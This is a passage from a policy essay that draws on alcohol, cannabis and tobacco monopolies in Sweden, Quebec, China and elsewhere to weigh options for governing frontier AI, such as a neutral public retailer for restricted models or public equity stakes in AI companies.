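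The company itself has more interest in sales than its staff do, because its mark-up has to cover its costs and the state expects a return. Systembolaget's *Responsibility Report 2025* gives a return on equity of 1.4 per cent, down from 17.7 per cent the year before and well below the target of 5 to 15 per cent. The company attributes the fall mainly to lower volumes and a shift towards weaker drinks, on which it earns less, and admits that it did not cut its costs fast enough. Higher sales would help a company in that position, but a 2019 directive from the state, its owner, forbids Systembolaget to try to increase its volume or turnover.

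Shop managers' salaries gave them no reason to sell more wine, but suppliers still profited from higher sales. In January 2003 an anonymous letter accused the manager of a shop south of Stockholm of taking benefits from two suppliers in return for better shelf space. Fredberg and Pregmark report that an internal investigation found the practice in many shops. Twenty managers lost their jobs, and the prosecutor later thought that as many as 100 people might be involved.

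### Do disinterested sellers refuse more customers?

The studies of privatisation cannot isolate the effect of disinterested management, because other conditions changed along with the seller's motive. Age checks offer a better test, since prices and the number of shops have little effect on whether a clerk asks for an identity card.

Rossow, Karlsson and Raitasalo (2008), in *Old enough for a beer?*, sent 18-year-olds who looked younger to buy alcohol in Finland and Norway. The buyers succeeded in 48 per cent of 460 attempts. Staff in the monopoly shops asked for identification more often and sold less often than staff elsewhere, even after the researchers allowed for the salesperson's age and sex and how crowded the shop was.

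However, specialist shops may be stricter than supermarkets whoever owns them. *Why should I comply?* describes a Dutch test in which liquor stores refused young buyers on 54 per cent of visits, supermarkets on 19 per cent and cafeterias on none. Dutch liquor stores are private, so state ownership cannot explain the gap. Their staff sell alcohol all day and may be more used to asking for proof of age.

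Enforcement can also make private sellers strict. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* describes a municipality that sent test buyers to cigarette sellers and told the sellers how they had done. The refusal rate rose from 70.4 to 95.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 80.0 to 85.2 per cent in a comparison group. Systembolaget reports an age-check rate of 97.8 per cent for 2025, which is only slightly higher, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. But the Norwegian youth organisation Juvente has found minors buying alcohol in the state's Vinmonopolet shops as well as in grocers, according to Movendi International.

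State shops in Finland and Norway were stricter than other shops there, but some of the difference probably came from their specialised staff. Determined inspectors can also achieve much of the same strictness among private sellers.

### Quebec's state cannabis shops

Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018 and let each province decide how to sell it. In Quebec, a state company, the Société québécoise du cannabis (SQDC), runs all the shops. SQDC's *Strategic Plan 2027–2029* gives its mission as moving users to the legal market without encouraging them to use cannabis. In Ontario, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and Alberta, competing private firms run the shops.

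Childs and Christ (2026), in *Comparing cannabis retail systems in Canada*, collected about 21,000 prices from shop websites in June 2024. The average was $6.46 a gram in the private provinces and $6.50 in the four where government shops dominate, a difference too small to matter. Canada is a useful case because price usually changes with the type of seller. But the private provinces offered far more varieties and had nearly four times as many shops per person.

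More users in the private provinces bought only from legal sellers. Childs and Christ suggest that variety and convenience draw customers away from dealers, but note that other research links living near a cannabis shop to earlier and heavier use. They recorded what shops offered rather than what people bought, and did not adjust for differences in demand between provinces.

Other evidence on illegal sales is mixed. *Proximity to Legal Cannabis Stores in Canada and Use of Cannabis Sources*, which covers 2019 to 2021, reports that users in Ontario and the Atlantic provinces were less likely than Quebeckers to buy from a dealer but more likely to buy from an illegal shop.

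Quebec looks better on cannabis use. National surveys from 2018 to 2023 found that use was least common there. According to Global News (2026), 14 per cent of Quebeckers aged 15 and over used cannabis before legalisation, 20 per cent in 2021 and 17 per cent in 2025. Among those aged 15 to 20, the share fell from 28 per cent in 2018 to 19 per cent.

The shops may be only partly responsible for lower cannabis use among young people in Quebec. *The implementation and public health impacts of cannabis legalization in Canada* reports that the province also set the minimum age at 21, banned home growing and limited the strength of edibles and extracts, any of which could have reduced use. SQDC made $132.4 million in net income in its 2025–26 financial year, and SQDC (2026) reports that $250.6 million will go to a fund for preventing and treating addiction. Fosdick and Scott opposed this kind of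 earmarking because they thought prevention should compete for money from the general budget.

### How AI developers earn their money

The case for disinterested management of AI rests on analogy. Developers of frontier models earn money in several ways, and each creates a different temptation.

Businesses mostly pay by the token, as Anthropic's Mythos customers do, so the developer earns more with every request and the most from its heaviest users. Most individuals pay a fixed monthly subscription or nothing. A subscriber who uses the model all day costs the developer more than one who rarely opens it, so the developer gains by keeping people subscribed, and only indirectly by getting them to use the model more. Advertising creates the incentive closest to a liquor seller's, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that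 it would test advertisements in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT.

Advertising is the most worrying source of income for harms of heavy use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Charging by the token matters more for rare misuse, because it rewards a developer for approving doubtful applicants who would spend heavily.

### A neutral retailer for restricted models

A government could put a public retailer between the developers and users of restricted models, as Sweden puts Systembolaget between breweries and drinkers. Each developer would set its own price. The retailer would add the same mark-up to every model, check applicants and pay its staff fixed salaries. The models could keep running on the developers' computers.

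Suppose a security firm that describes its work vaguely would spend $1 million a year on a restricted model. If the developer decides whether to sell, it loses most of that money by refusing. If a government retailer with a 15 per cent mark-up decides, the retailer loses $150,000 by refusing, but the employee who refuses loses nothing. A retailer funded by a fixed public budget would lose nothing either, and would avoid the trouble Systembolaget had in 2025. With only one retailer, the firm could not apply to a less strict competitor.

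The developer would still lose its share of any sale the retailer refused, so it would still have a reason to press for approval. It could lobby the government, or court the retailer's staff as Swedish suppliers courted shop managers. The staff would also face harder decisions than shop assistants do, because no document proves that a security firm will use an attack tool only on its own clients.

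A neutral retailer also would not slow the race to build stronger models. Developers would compete to supply it, just as distillers compete for shelf space at Systembolaget, and they would still sell their ordinary models directly. Each developer would have a reason to keep as many abilities as possible unrestricted, so that it could sell them without the retailer.

A sole retailer also has power over its suppliers. Konkurrensverket (2025), the Swedish competition authority, reported that it had opened a case over Systembolaget's plan to make suppliers report climate data. Systembolaget has since dropped the plan. A sole retailer of AI could use the same power to demand better safeguards, or to impose conditions unrelated to safety.

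### Public benefit companies and a public option

Some developers have already accepted limits on the pursuit of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a form of American company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' returns. This legally protects directors who turn away a profitable customer. But the form does not cap returns, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, and employees who hold shares still gain when sales grow. The Gothenburg company was much stricter. It limited its owners to a return of 5 or 6 per cent, and its managers earned nothing from spirits. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, but it gave up the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

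On Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose an AI public option, which would add a seller without a profit motive and leave for-profit sellers in business. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with properly licensed data and public supercomputers. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but rate it far ahead on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules. They prefer a public option to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the shares in the large AI companies, because owning shares would give the government a financial interest in raising their value.

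A public option could put pressure on private firms to treat ordinary users better, for example by offering a chatbot without advertising. It would do little against rare misuse, because applicants it refused could go to a private seller. Britain's early disinterested pubs had the same problem. A historian whom Talbot quotes says that the public "voted with their feet". English drinkers could go elsewhere, while those in Gothenburg had no other place to buy a glass of *brännvin*.

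### Would a seller without profit serve its customers?

Critics of state shops object that a seller who gains nothing from a sale has little reason to please the buyer or to improve. Systembolaget's past gives them some support, since for decades it served customers over the counter, often after a long wait. Fredberg and Pregmark trace its improvement to December 1991, when Christmas crowds overwhelmed the shops and the company hesitantly began to try self-service and longer hours. Since 2013 it has won national service awards year after year, ahead of hotels and spas.

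Fear of losing its monopoly seems to have replaced profit as Systembolaget's incentive. The company needs public support to keep the monopoly, and it tracks that support closely. This fear has also made it cautious. Its managers found that staff wanted "both belt and suspenders" in everything they did, and a manager of online projects once struggled to get money because the company planned all budgets 18 months ahead. In some months from the summer of 2021, a private wine importer made more home deliveries than Systembolaget.

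With AI, private developers would still improve the models, so a slow retailer would not stop technical progress. But it could delay access, and an 18-month planning cycle would leave approved users several versions behind.

Public opinion would also put less pressure on the retailer to provide good service than it does in Sweden. Millions of Swedes buy wine and would notice bad service, but only a few thousand organisations might apply for a restricted model. The public would hear if the retailer approved an attacker, but would rarely hear that a hospital's security team had waited six months. Staff would gain nothing from approving anyone and would risk a scandal if they approved the wrong applicant, so they would probably refuse too often. A government could set deadlines for decisions, as Anthropic does for two of its tiers, and let rejected applicants appeal. But judging staff by how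 many applicants they approved would give them a reason to approve doubtful ones, which is the problem the neutral retailer was supposed to solve.

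## When the state depends on the revenue: tobacco monopolies

Sweden can afford to forbid Systembolaget to try to increase sales, because the company's profit is a tiny part of the national budget. Tobacco monopolies have often been much more important to their governments' budgets, and their history shows how a state treats a harmful product when it needs the money. This is relevant to AI because American politicians proposed in 2026 that the public own large stakes in the companies that build frontier models.

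### How a régie raised money

The Spanish crown set up a tobacco monopoly in 1636. France, Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and Japan later did the same, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). Many of the monopolies also covered colonies. Britain left the trade to private merchants. The tobacco monopolies, like the early alcohol ones, brought in money that governments found hard to raise through other taxes.

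In a full régie, farmers needed the state's permission to grow tobacco and had to sell it their leaf at a price it set. State factories made the cigars, snuff and cigarettes, and licensed shops sold them at fixed prices. The state kept what remained after paying the farmers, the factories and the shopkeepers, so the monopoly worked like a tax. The tax was easy to collect because officials had to watch a few factories instead of thousands of merchants. Austria also gave disabled soldiers preference for shop licences as a form of welfare. Japan took over tobacco manufacture in 1904, when it needed money for its war with Russia.

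The state tobacco monopolies of western Europe gave up manufacturing around the end of the twentieth century. France privatised its state company, which merged with Spain's in 1999, in 1995. Austria and Italy sold theirs to British firms soon afterwards. All four countries kept only their retail monopolies and now earn money from tobacco mainly through taxes.

Seventeen countries and Taiwan still own all or part of a tobacco company. Together these companies make more than half of the world's cigarettes, and most of those come from China.

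### China's monopoly

Caixin's *China Appoints Taxation Veteran to Head State Tobacco Monopoly* (2026) explains that China's tobacco regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, and its cigarette maker, the China National Tobacco Corporation, are one institution with two names. The article reports the appointment of Yao Laiying, a former deputy head of the national tax administration, to lead it. The company had 96 per cent of the Chinese market in 2022, and people in China smoke nearly half of the world's cigarettes.

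The profit and tax payments of China's tobacco industry reached a record 1.65 trillion yuan (about $244 billion) in 2025. World Trade Scanner's *China Smoking Habit Fuels Government Revenue*, which reprints a New York Times report, puts that at about 7 per cent of national government revenue, nearly as much as China says it spends on defence. Some places depend on tobacco far more, such as Kunming, the capital of Yunnan province, where tobacco taxes supplied more than half of the city budget in 2024.

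The monopoly that earns this money also helps write the health rules. Chinese law entrusts it with policy on cigarette packaging, according to the Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2020* (2020), and Chinese packs carry a one-line warning beside pictures of pandas and national monuments. Public health agencies have one of the eight seats on the government committee that sets tobacco control policy, while the monopoly and its parent ministry have two, according to The Examination's *China Tobacco by the numbers*.

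Ray Yip, who used to run the Gates Foundation's China office, told The Examination that China's state tobacco monopoly is "both a player and the referee". China ratified the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005, but the official Chinese translation changed the English "shall" to "should" at least 68 times, making obligations read like advice. Executives from the monopoly later wrote a book celebrating the changes. Around 2017 the monopoly also blocked a national ban on smoking indoors, leaving the matter to local governments, whose enforcement is often weak.

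The Chinese government has tried to loosen this arrangement. In *State Council reform to tackle role of big tobacco in policy-making*, Moore reported a plan to make the newly created National Health Commission responsible for carrying out the treaty. The change seems to have had limited effect. Four of the monopoly's executives were in China's delegation to a treaty meeting in 2021, and the Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) still recommended a law to keep the industry off the bodies that make tobacco policy.

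Between 2003 and 2023, cigarette consumption rose 39 per cent in China and fell 26 per cent in the rest of the world. State ownership probably doesn't explain all of this, since Chinese incomes grew quickly over the same period while cigarettes stayed cheap, at about $3 a pack on average. The share of Chinese adults who smoke has fallen, partly because fewer young people start, although total sales have kept growing.

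### The tax rise of 2015

A government that depends on tobacco revenue can collect more tax while selling fewer cigarettes. In May 2015 China raised its wholesale tax on cigarettes from 5 to 11 per cent, and prices rose by more than 10 per cent. Caixin's *China Urged to Raise Tobacco Taxes as Health Costs Outpace Industry Revenue* (2026) reports that wholesale sales in the first month were 15.9 per cent lower than a year earlier, while the tax collected on them rose by 4 billion yuan. The monthly fall may exaggerate the effect, since shops had a reason to stock up before the increase, but China also recorded its first annual drop in cigarette consumption in nearly two decades.

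China has not raised the tax since. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, the opponents of tighter rules are state cigarette companies, local governments that fear losing tax revenue, and restaurants and cafés that fear losing customers. A tax rise can help the national treasury and still hurt a city whose budget depends on its cigarette factory.

The costs of smoking also fall on different people from those who collect the revenue. Ma, in *China has the world's largest smoking population. Is it harming the economy?*, cites a Beijing university study which found that the tobacco industry now does the national economy more harm than good. Even if that is right, the finance officials who receive the revenue this year will not have to pay for the lung cancer that smoking causes decades later.

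The monopoly has been much stricter with products that compete with its own. After it gained power over e-cigarettes in 2022, it banned flavoured ones and limited where shops could sell them. These rules may well protect teenagers, but they also protect cigarette sales. *Do China's e-cigarette control policies work?* describes the monopoly's double role of regulator and cigarette seller as a fundamental conflict of interest.

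### Owning part of a company

A government can have the same conflict of interest without a monopoly. Japan owns more than a third of Japan Tobacco, which is run like a private company and competes with Philip Morris in about 130 countries. When Bangladesh raised taxes that hurt the company, Japan's foreign ministry complained. *Smoking cessation* (Murphy and Crossley, 2019), an investigation for the BMJ, found that the governments of China and Japan were at odds with their commitments under the tobacco treaty.

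Bangladesh's government also holds shares in a private tobacco company. Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'*, interviewed officials, campaigners, journalists and researchers about why the country had not adopted rules against industry interference. In one episode, the health ministry's small tobacco control unit asked for a halt to cigarette production, and the government rejected the request within an hour. The shareholding is one possible reason, but a halt would also have reduced tax revenue and employment.

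Thailand shows that a state can own a tobacco company and still regulate tobacco strictly. It has raised tobacco taxes and required plain packs with graphic warnings, and it excludes the state tobacco company from the committee that writes its health rules. The company's sales halved between 2013 and 2022. Some of its customers may have switched to Philip Morris, its main rival, but the whole market was also shrinking.

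*Contradictions and Conflicts*, a report that FinChannel summarises, found no clear difference in health policies or disease burden between countries with large state tobacco companies and those without. Such a comparison can easily miss an effect, since the countries also differ in income, population age and how long their people have smoked.

### What happened when governments opened the market

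In most of the cases researchers have studied, smoking rose after private companies took over state tobacco monopolies, which suggests that state ownership is not the main problem.

During the 1980s the US government used the threat of trade sanctions to open Asian cigarette markets to American brands. Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand gave way. *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia* (Chaloupka and Laixuthai, 1996) compared these four with six Asian countries that continued to limit foreign brands. Its statistical model controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as a long-established habit of heavy smoking. It estimated that by 1991 consumption per person in the four was nearly 10 per cent higher than it would have been if their markets had stayed closed.

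The US National Cancer Institute's *Licit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2020) reviews later studies, all of which found that freer trade went with more smoking, though one found the effect only in poorer countries. It also gives the institute's own estimates from two data sets, each covering more than 120 countries. A country whose imports grew by 10 per cent relative to its economy smoked about 0.7 per cent more in one data set and about 5 per cent more in the other. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, and because the measure counts imports of every kind, it is only a rough guide to how open a cigarette market is.

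Selling the state company outright seems to have had similar effects. In 2011 Gilmore, Fooks and McKee reviewed the research on tobacco privatisation. They concluded that private owners advertised more, distributed cigarettes more effectively and charged less, so more people smoked and they started younger. The new owners also lobbied against health laws. Governments received less money than they expected, because buyers avoided competitive tenders, negotiated long tax holidays and were complicit in smuggling.

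Most of the former Soviet Union privatised its tobacco industry in the 1990s. Cigarette consumption across the fifteen republics rose by 40 per cent between 1991 and 2000, with the increase concentrated in countries where international tobacco companies had invested. In Uzbekistan, British American Tobacco got the cigarette tax cut by about half. Russians smoked 81 per cent more in 2000 than in 1990, according to *Tobacco control in the Russian Federation*. These figures probably overstate the effect of privatisation, because cigarettes were scarce in Soviet shops around 1990 and the economic collapse changed much else that could have affected smoking.

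Ethiopia's experience gives more support to taking the state out of the tobacco business. It sold its tobacco monopoly to Japan Tobacco's international arm for $1 billion in 2017 and passed a strong tobacco law two years later. *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference* suggests that the sale reflected the government's commitment to the treaty, but that the government may also have needed the money. The new owner kept the monopoly rights, so the sale did not bring in competing brands. It also gave the Japanese state an indirect financial interest in Ethiopian tobacco sales.

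### How both findings can be true

A state that owns a cigarette company has a reason to delay health laws. A company with competitors has a reason to advertise, cut prices and launch new brands, but a monopolist can keep its customers without doing any of these. In the 1990s the American campaign group Essential Action observed in *Addicted to Profit* that China's monopoly had advertised very little until foreign brands arrived, after which cigarette advertising increased dramatically.

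A sluggish state monopoly can therefore sell fewer cigarettes than competing private firms would, even while it obstructs health policy. The effect of ending the monopoly depends on the rules that replace it. Thailand had to admit American cigarettes, but an international trade panel ruled in 1990 that the country could keep its advertising ban as long as the ban applied to every brand. Most former Soviet republics let in foreign companies before they had effective tobacco laws.

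The National Cancer Institute describes a Thai study that illustrates the same point with prices. The Thai government sets the price of cigarettes, so when a trade agreement reduced the tariff on imports from 22.5 to 5 per cent, it could keep prices the same or let them fall. Smoking would not change if prices stayed the same, but it would rise if they fell, and the study projected 134 more deaths in 2023 in that case.

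Neither set of studies covers a state tobacco seller that closely resembles a Nordic alcohol shop, with orders to reduce smoking and an owner that does not need the revenue. No country has tried this arrangement with tobacco.

### Proposals for a seller with a health mandate

People who study state tobacco companies disagree about what to do with them. Some think a government that profits from smoking will never regulate it properly and should sell the company. Others would keep the company public but exclude it from health policy. A smaller group would keep the company and direct it to serve public health. This group includes Scott Hogg, a doctor who co-wrote one of the few academic papers on these companies. He told The Examination that a government in control of the industry may be able to use that control to benefit health.

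The Australian researcher Ron Borland proposed a version of this in 2003. Under his "regulated market model", a public agency would be the only legal buyer of cigarettes from manufacturers and the only supplier to shops. Manufacturers would compete for the agency's orders instead of for smokers. The agency would control brands, packaging and promotion, and could favour less harmful products. The neutral retailer for restricted AI models would work much the same way, but would also check each customer.

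In the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Curing the Addiction*, Callard, Thompson and Collishaw proposed transferring the whole tobacco business from profit-seeking companies to an organisation that helps people quit. This could be a private body run in the public interest, a state-owned company or a licensing commission. Callard and colleagues have also argued that China's monopoly fails to reduce smoking because it was not designed to, and that a public company can pursue whatever goal its owner sets.

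Buying out the manufacturers would be expensive. If a government borrowed the money and planned to repay it from cigarette sales, it would depend on those sales from the start. Even if the new supplier made no profit, the government would still collect tobacco taxes and would lose revenue if people smoked less. Vietnam's government limited how much leaf farmers could grow for the domestic market in 2007, but it also invested heavily in tobacco production and planned to export the surplus.

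Hungary restricted tobacco shops without creating a supplier committed to public health. From July 2013, only holders of a state concession could sell tobacco, in shops that children may not enter, and the number of outlets fell from around 40,000 to several thousand. Opposition politicians and journalists alleged that many concessions went to people close to the governing party, Fidesz, which the government denied. Closing most of the competition made each concession valuable, which made it tempting to give them to allies. Permits to sell or use restricted AI models would create the same temptation if there were few of them.

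### Public stakes in AI companies

Just before the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the shares in companies such as OpenAI and put them into a wealth fund that would distribute the gains. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts this holding at $7 trillion.

According to Cappelletti and Kim's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked to meet Sanders. Altman told him he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50 per cent. The same week, President Trump described a possible "partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposal under which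 OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic stayed out. In October, Cameron still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

Supporters of government stakes in AI companies see them as a way to share the gains from AI and give citizens a say in it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government shareholdings overlook their "civic dividends". Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies might welcome this as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

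The tobacco cases give some support to Kimball and Zuckerman. Japan's and Bangladesh's stakes in tobacco companies gave those companies an ally in government. But neither stake gave the state a monopoly, and a public holding in several AI companies would not either. The companies would still compete for customers with advertising, lower prices and stronger models. The government would have the same reason as China to protect sales, without the sluggishness that probably limited sales under the old monopolies.

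### If safety meant selling less

How much AI revenue would distort policy depends on its share of the budget. The US federal government takes in roughly $5 trillion a year. A $7 trillion fund that paid out 5 per cent annually would yield $350 billion, or 7 per cent of federal revenue, about the share that tobacco supplies in China. AI companies that are still struggling to make a profit could not pay that much soon. A donated stake of a few per cent would be worth far less and would be easier for a government to ignore.

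Falling share prices could discourage the government from restricting AI even before the fund received any dividends. When China raises cigarette taxes, it gives up some sales each year. But if the US government ordered AI companies to delay their next models, investors would immediately expect lower profits for years to come. A 10 per cent fall in share prices would cost the fund $700 billion on paper. If the fund also paid every household, as Alaska's oil fund pays residents, voters would have a personal reason to oppose the order.

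The conflict would be weaker for rare misuse, since refusing a few dangerous customers loses little revenue and a government would bear much of the damage from an attack. An attack would also be sudden and public, unlike deaths from smoking, which happen one at a time and decades later. A state with AI shares might therefore support vetting customers carefully. It would find it much harder to take a popular model offline, as it did with Fable in June, or to discourage people from spending hours a day with a chatbot. It might also be tempted to restrict open-weight models to protect its revenue rather than the public, since users can download these models instead of paying the companies it part-owns, much as China's monopoly cracked down on flavoured e-cigarettes.

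A larger stake would give a government more reason to protect a company's sales, but also more power to limit them. With the half share in Sanders's plan, it could instruct a company to accept lower sales, as Sweden instructs Systembolaget. It could not give that order as a shareholder with the tenth in Altman's plan, though it would still share in the profits. Sanders's plan is therefore more useful than Altman's if the government is willing to give up revenue, but riskier if it wants the money.

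The government could also reduce its dependence by selling the shares gradually. Norway puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, so pumping less oil reduces what the fund receives in future but not what it already holds. If an American fund kept half of every American AI company, public savings would be tied to the industry the government was supposed to restrain. Exchanging those shares for investments across the world economy would still make the public richer, and the fund would lose much less if the government had to slow the industry down.

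## Limiting how much is sold

A government that doesn't need the revenue can choose to sell less. The Nordic alcohol monopolies limit sales with rules that apply to every customer, although most drink moderately. WHO lists higher taxes, advertising bans and limits on availability among its "best buys", the measures it considers most cost-effective for reducing harm from alcohol. The argument for restricting everyone is based on a theory about how drinking varies across a population.

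### The total consumption theory

The French demographer Sully Ledermann noticed in the 1950s that regions of France where people drank more on average also had more deaths from cirrhosis. In *Alcool, Alcoolisme, Alcoolisation* he argued that drinking always follows the same lopsided curve, with most people near the low end and a long tail of heavier drinkers. If so, a population's average consumption determines its share of heavy drinkers.

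The Norwegian sociologist Ole-Jørgen Skog later argued for a looser version, in which people adjust their drinking to the habits of those around them, so light, moderate and heavy drinkers tend to move up or down together. *The use of epidemiology in alcohol research* (Rossow and Norström, 2012) reports that no clear line separates alcoholics from everyone else. A measure that makes everyone drink a little less should therefore shrink the group that drinks dangerously.

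Rossow and Norström give another reason to restrict everyone. A heavy drinker is more likely than a moderate one to have an accident or get into a fight, but there are so many moderate drinkers that they account for most of these incidents, which a programme aimed only at alcoholics would miss.

Large, sudden changes in drinking support the theory. After Denmark raised its spirits taxes sharply in 1917, per capita consumption fell by about 80 per cent in two years, and Skog made a strong case that suicides fell as a result. The Soviet anti-alcohol campaign of 1985 to 1987 cut estimated consumption by 25 per cent, and deaths from alcohol fell markedly.

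### Do heavy drinkers follow the average?

The main criticism is that average and heavy drinking may be correlated simply because the average includes what heavy drinkers consume. Nelson (2013), in *Meta-analysis of alcohol price and income elasticities*, attributes this point to Duffy. The OECD estimates that heavy drinkers make up 4 to 14 per cent of the population, depending on the country, and drink 31 to 54 per cent of the alcohol. When they drink more, the average rises even if nobody else does, so the correlation does not prove that persuading moderate drinkers to cut back would affect heavy drinkers.

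In some recent cases the heaviest drinkers drank more while average drinking fell or barely changed. Tran, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in self-reported alcohol consumption at high and low consumption*, compared surveys of Lithuanian drinkers from 2015 and from 2020, early in the pandemic. Average drinking fell by 7 per cent, but the heaviest tenth drank 34 per cent more. The reported amounts can't be right, since they imply that the average drinker drank about 42 litres of pure alcohol a year, and fewer than four in ten people approached took part. But *Changes in Alcohol Consumption during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a similar pattern in Norway, where the average barely changed while the top 5 to 10 per cent of drinkers drank substantially more.

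Harm also does not always rise and fall with average consumption. Icelanders and Norwegians have drunk much more since the early 1990s without a matching rise in harm. *Trends in Australian Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms, 2010–2023* (Vieira, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that most harms rose substantially while tax and import records showed only a slight increase in drinking. Surveys and wastewater tests showed a fall, so it is uncertain whether drinking in Australia rose or fell.

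Rossow and Mäkelä (2021) replied to the critics, who include the alcohol industry, in *Public Health Thinking Around Alcohol-Related Harm*. They reviewed the research and concluded that when average drinking rises, drinkers at every level drink more, including heavy drinkers. Other researchers defend a weaker claim, that groups usually change their drinking in the same direction but by different amounts. *Alcohol*, a review for the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations, calls this "soft" collectivity. When Finland cut alcohol taxes by a third in 2004, for example, deaths from alcohol rose mainly among unemployed people and early retirees.

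The best answer to Duffy comes from policies that change the price for everyone, because researchers can then look at heavy drinkers separately. In 2009 Illinois raised its tax on beer by 21 per cent and on wine and spirits by 90 per cent. Gapstur and colleagues cite a study that found heavy-drinking households then cut their alcohol purchases by 6.4 per cent compared with other states. The pandemic is a poorer test of sales limits because it also isolated and frightened people. The theory seems sound as a rough guide to what general restrictions do, but a government can't assume that harm is falling just because average consumption is.

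### The number of shops

Gapstur and colleagues judge that there is sufficient evidence that fewer outlets mean less drinking. In England, areas with the strictest licensing policies had 5 per cent fewer hospital admissions for alcohol than areas with none. The effect on sales is harder to estimate, but the Swedish projections assumed that tripling the number of shops would raise sales by 9.5 per cent.

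Fewer shops also mean longer journeys. Katja Seim and Joel Waldfogel (2013), in *Public Monopoly and Economic Efficiency*, used the locations of Pennsylvania's state liquor shops to estimate how much customers lose. They calculated that private sellers would open about two and a half times as many shops, and that the state ran just over half the number that would maximise welfare. The network looked more like that of a seller trying to make a profit, and sharing it with its employees, than that of one trying to serve the public. A government that gives great weight to deaths from drinking might still accept the longer journeys.

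### The Swedish Saturday trial

Sweden closed its alcohol shops on Saturdays as a trial in the summer of 1981, and permanently a year later. In February 2000 it reopened them on Saturdays in part of the country, which gave researchers a rare controlled trial of a sales restriction. Norström and Skog (2001), in *Effekter av lördagsöppna Systembolagsbutiker*, report the results for all 17 months of the trial.

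The researchers chose the trial areas rather than assigning them at random, and picked areas that differed in how urban they were and how close they lay to Denmark, where shops already opened on Saturdays. The trial areas were Stockholm, Skåne in the far south and the four northernmost counties, with 3.8 million people in all. Seven other counties, with 3.0 million people, kept their shops closed on Saturdays as a comparison. Another seven counties lay between the two groups as a buffer, to keep cross-border shopping from distorting the results.

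Like Wagenaar and Holder in Iowa, Norström and Skog used an interrupted time series, with monthly figures from January 1995 for the trial and comparison counties. The table shows the estimated percentage change after Saturday opening, with an asterisk marking results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | All trial counties | Stockholm | Skåne | The north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
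| Beer sales | +7.0* | +6.5* | +9.7* | +5.5* |
| Wine sales | +2.0* | +2.3 | +3.1* | +2.0* |
| Spirits sales | +3.0* | +3.1* | +3.3* | +1.3 |
| All alcohol sales | +3.2* | +3.4* | +4.2* | +2.7* |
| Weekend assaults | +0.2 | −3.9 | +1.6 | +11.0* |
| Weekend drink-driving offences | +8.3* | +14.1* | +7.6 | +2.8 |
| Positive breath tests, Saturday 10 a.m. to Sunday 2 p.m. | +21.7* | +30.2* | +5.8 | +23.4* |
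| Positive breath tests, Saturday 2 p.m. to Sunday 2 p.m. | +3.4 | +5.4 | +1.6 | +3.9 |

The evidence that sales rose is solid. The margin of error was about one percentage point, and sales in the buffer counties did not fall significantly, so cross-border shopping alone does not explain the increase. Restaurants did not lose trade, and the share of Swedes who said they had bought smuggled or home-made spirits stayed at about 8 per cent during the trial.

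The recorded rise in drink driving probably came from police checks near the shops that opened on Saturdays, which caught drivers still over the limit from the night before. Once Norström and Skog left out the four hours when the shops were open, the increase in positive breath tests shrank from 21.7 to 3.4 per cent and could have been due to chance. They also treated the rise in assaults in the north with caution, because sales there had risen less than in the other two areas and testing many outcomes will produce an occasional false positive.

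The trial was too small to settle whether Saturday opening caused harm. Earlier research suggested that a 1 per cent rise in sales leads to about 0.6 per cent more assaults and drink-driving offences. Swedes did about half their drinking at weekends, so if they drank all the extra alcohol then, weekend drinking would rise by 6.4 per cent and weekend harm by at most 4 per cent. But the margin of error was about 5 per cent for assaults and 7 per cent for drink driving, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of the size the researchers expected. In spring 2001, after a first report had found no effect on harm, parliament voted to open the shops on Saturdays throughout Sweden.

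Grönqvist and Niknami (2011), in *Alcohol Availability and Crime*, re-examined the trial using the conviction records of young men. Systembolaget sells only to people aged 20 or over, so they compared men aged 20 to 23 with those aged 17 and 18, in counties with and without Saturday opening. This method accounts for extra policing, provided it affects both age groups alike. They estimated that alcohol sales rose by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent and that Saturday crime rose by 18.7 per cent. They could not detect a rise in crime over the whole week, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. Some offenders may have committed crimes on Saturday that they would otherwise have committed on another day.

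Studies of other changes to opening times support the same conclusion. When Norway instead closed some of its monopoly shops on Saturdays, sales changed only modestly. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Restricting days of alcohol sales* describes four Swedish and American studies of extra days for take-away sales, which generally found more drinking but less clear links with harm. Gapstur and colleagues cite a much larger effect from Australia, where early closing of pubs was associated with 2.9 litres less alcohol per person a year. That estimate is less convincing than the Swedish figure because it covers 1901 to 2006, a period in which much else changed.

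### Price

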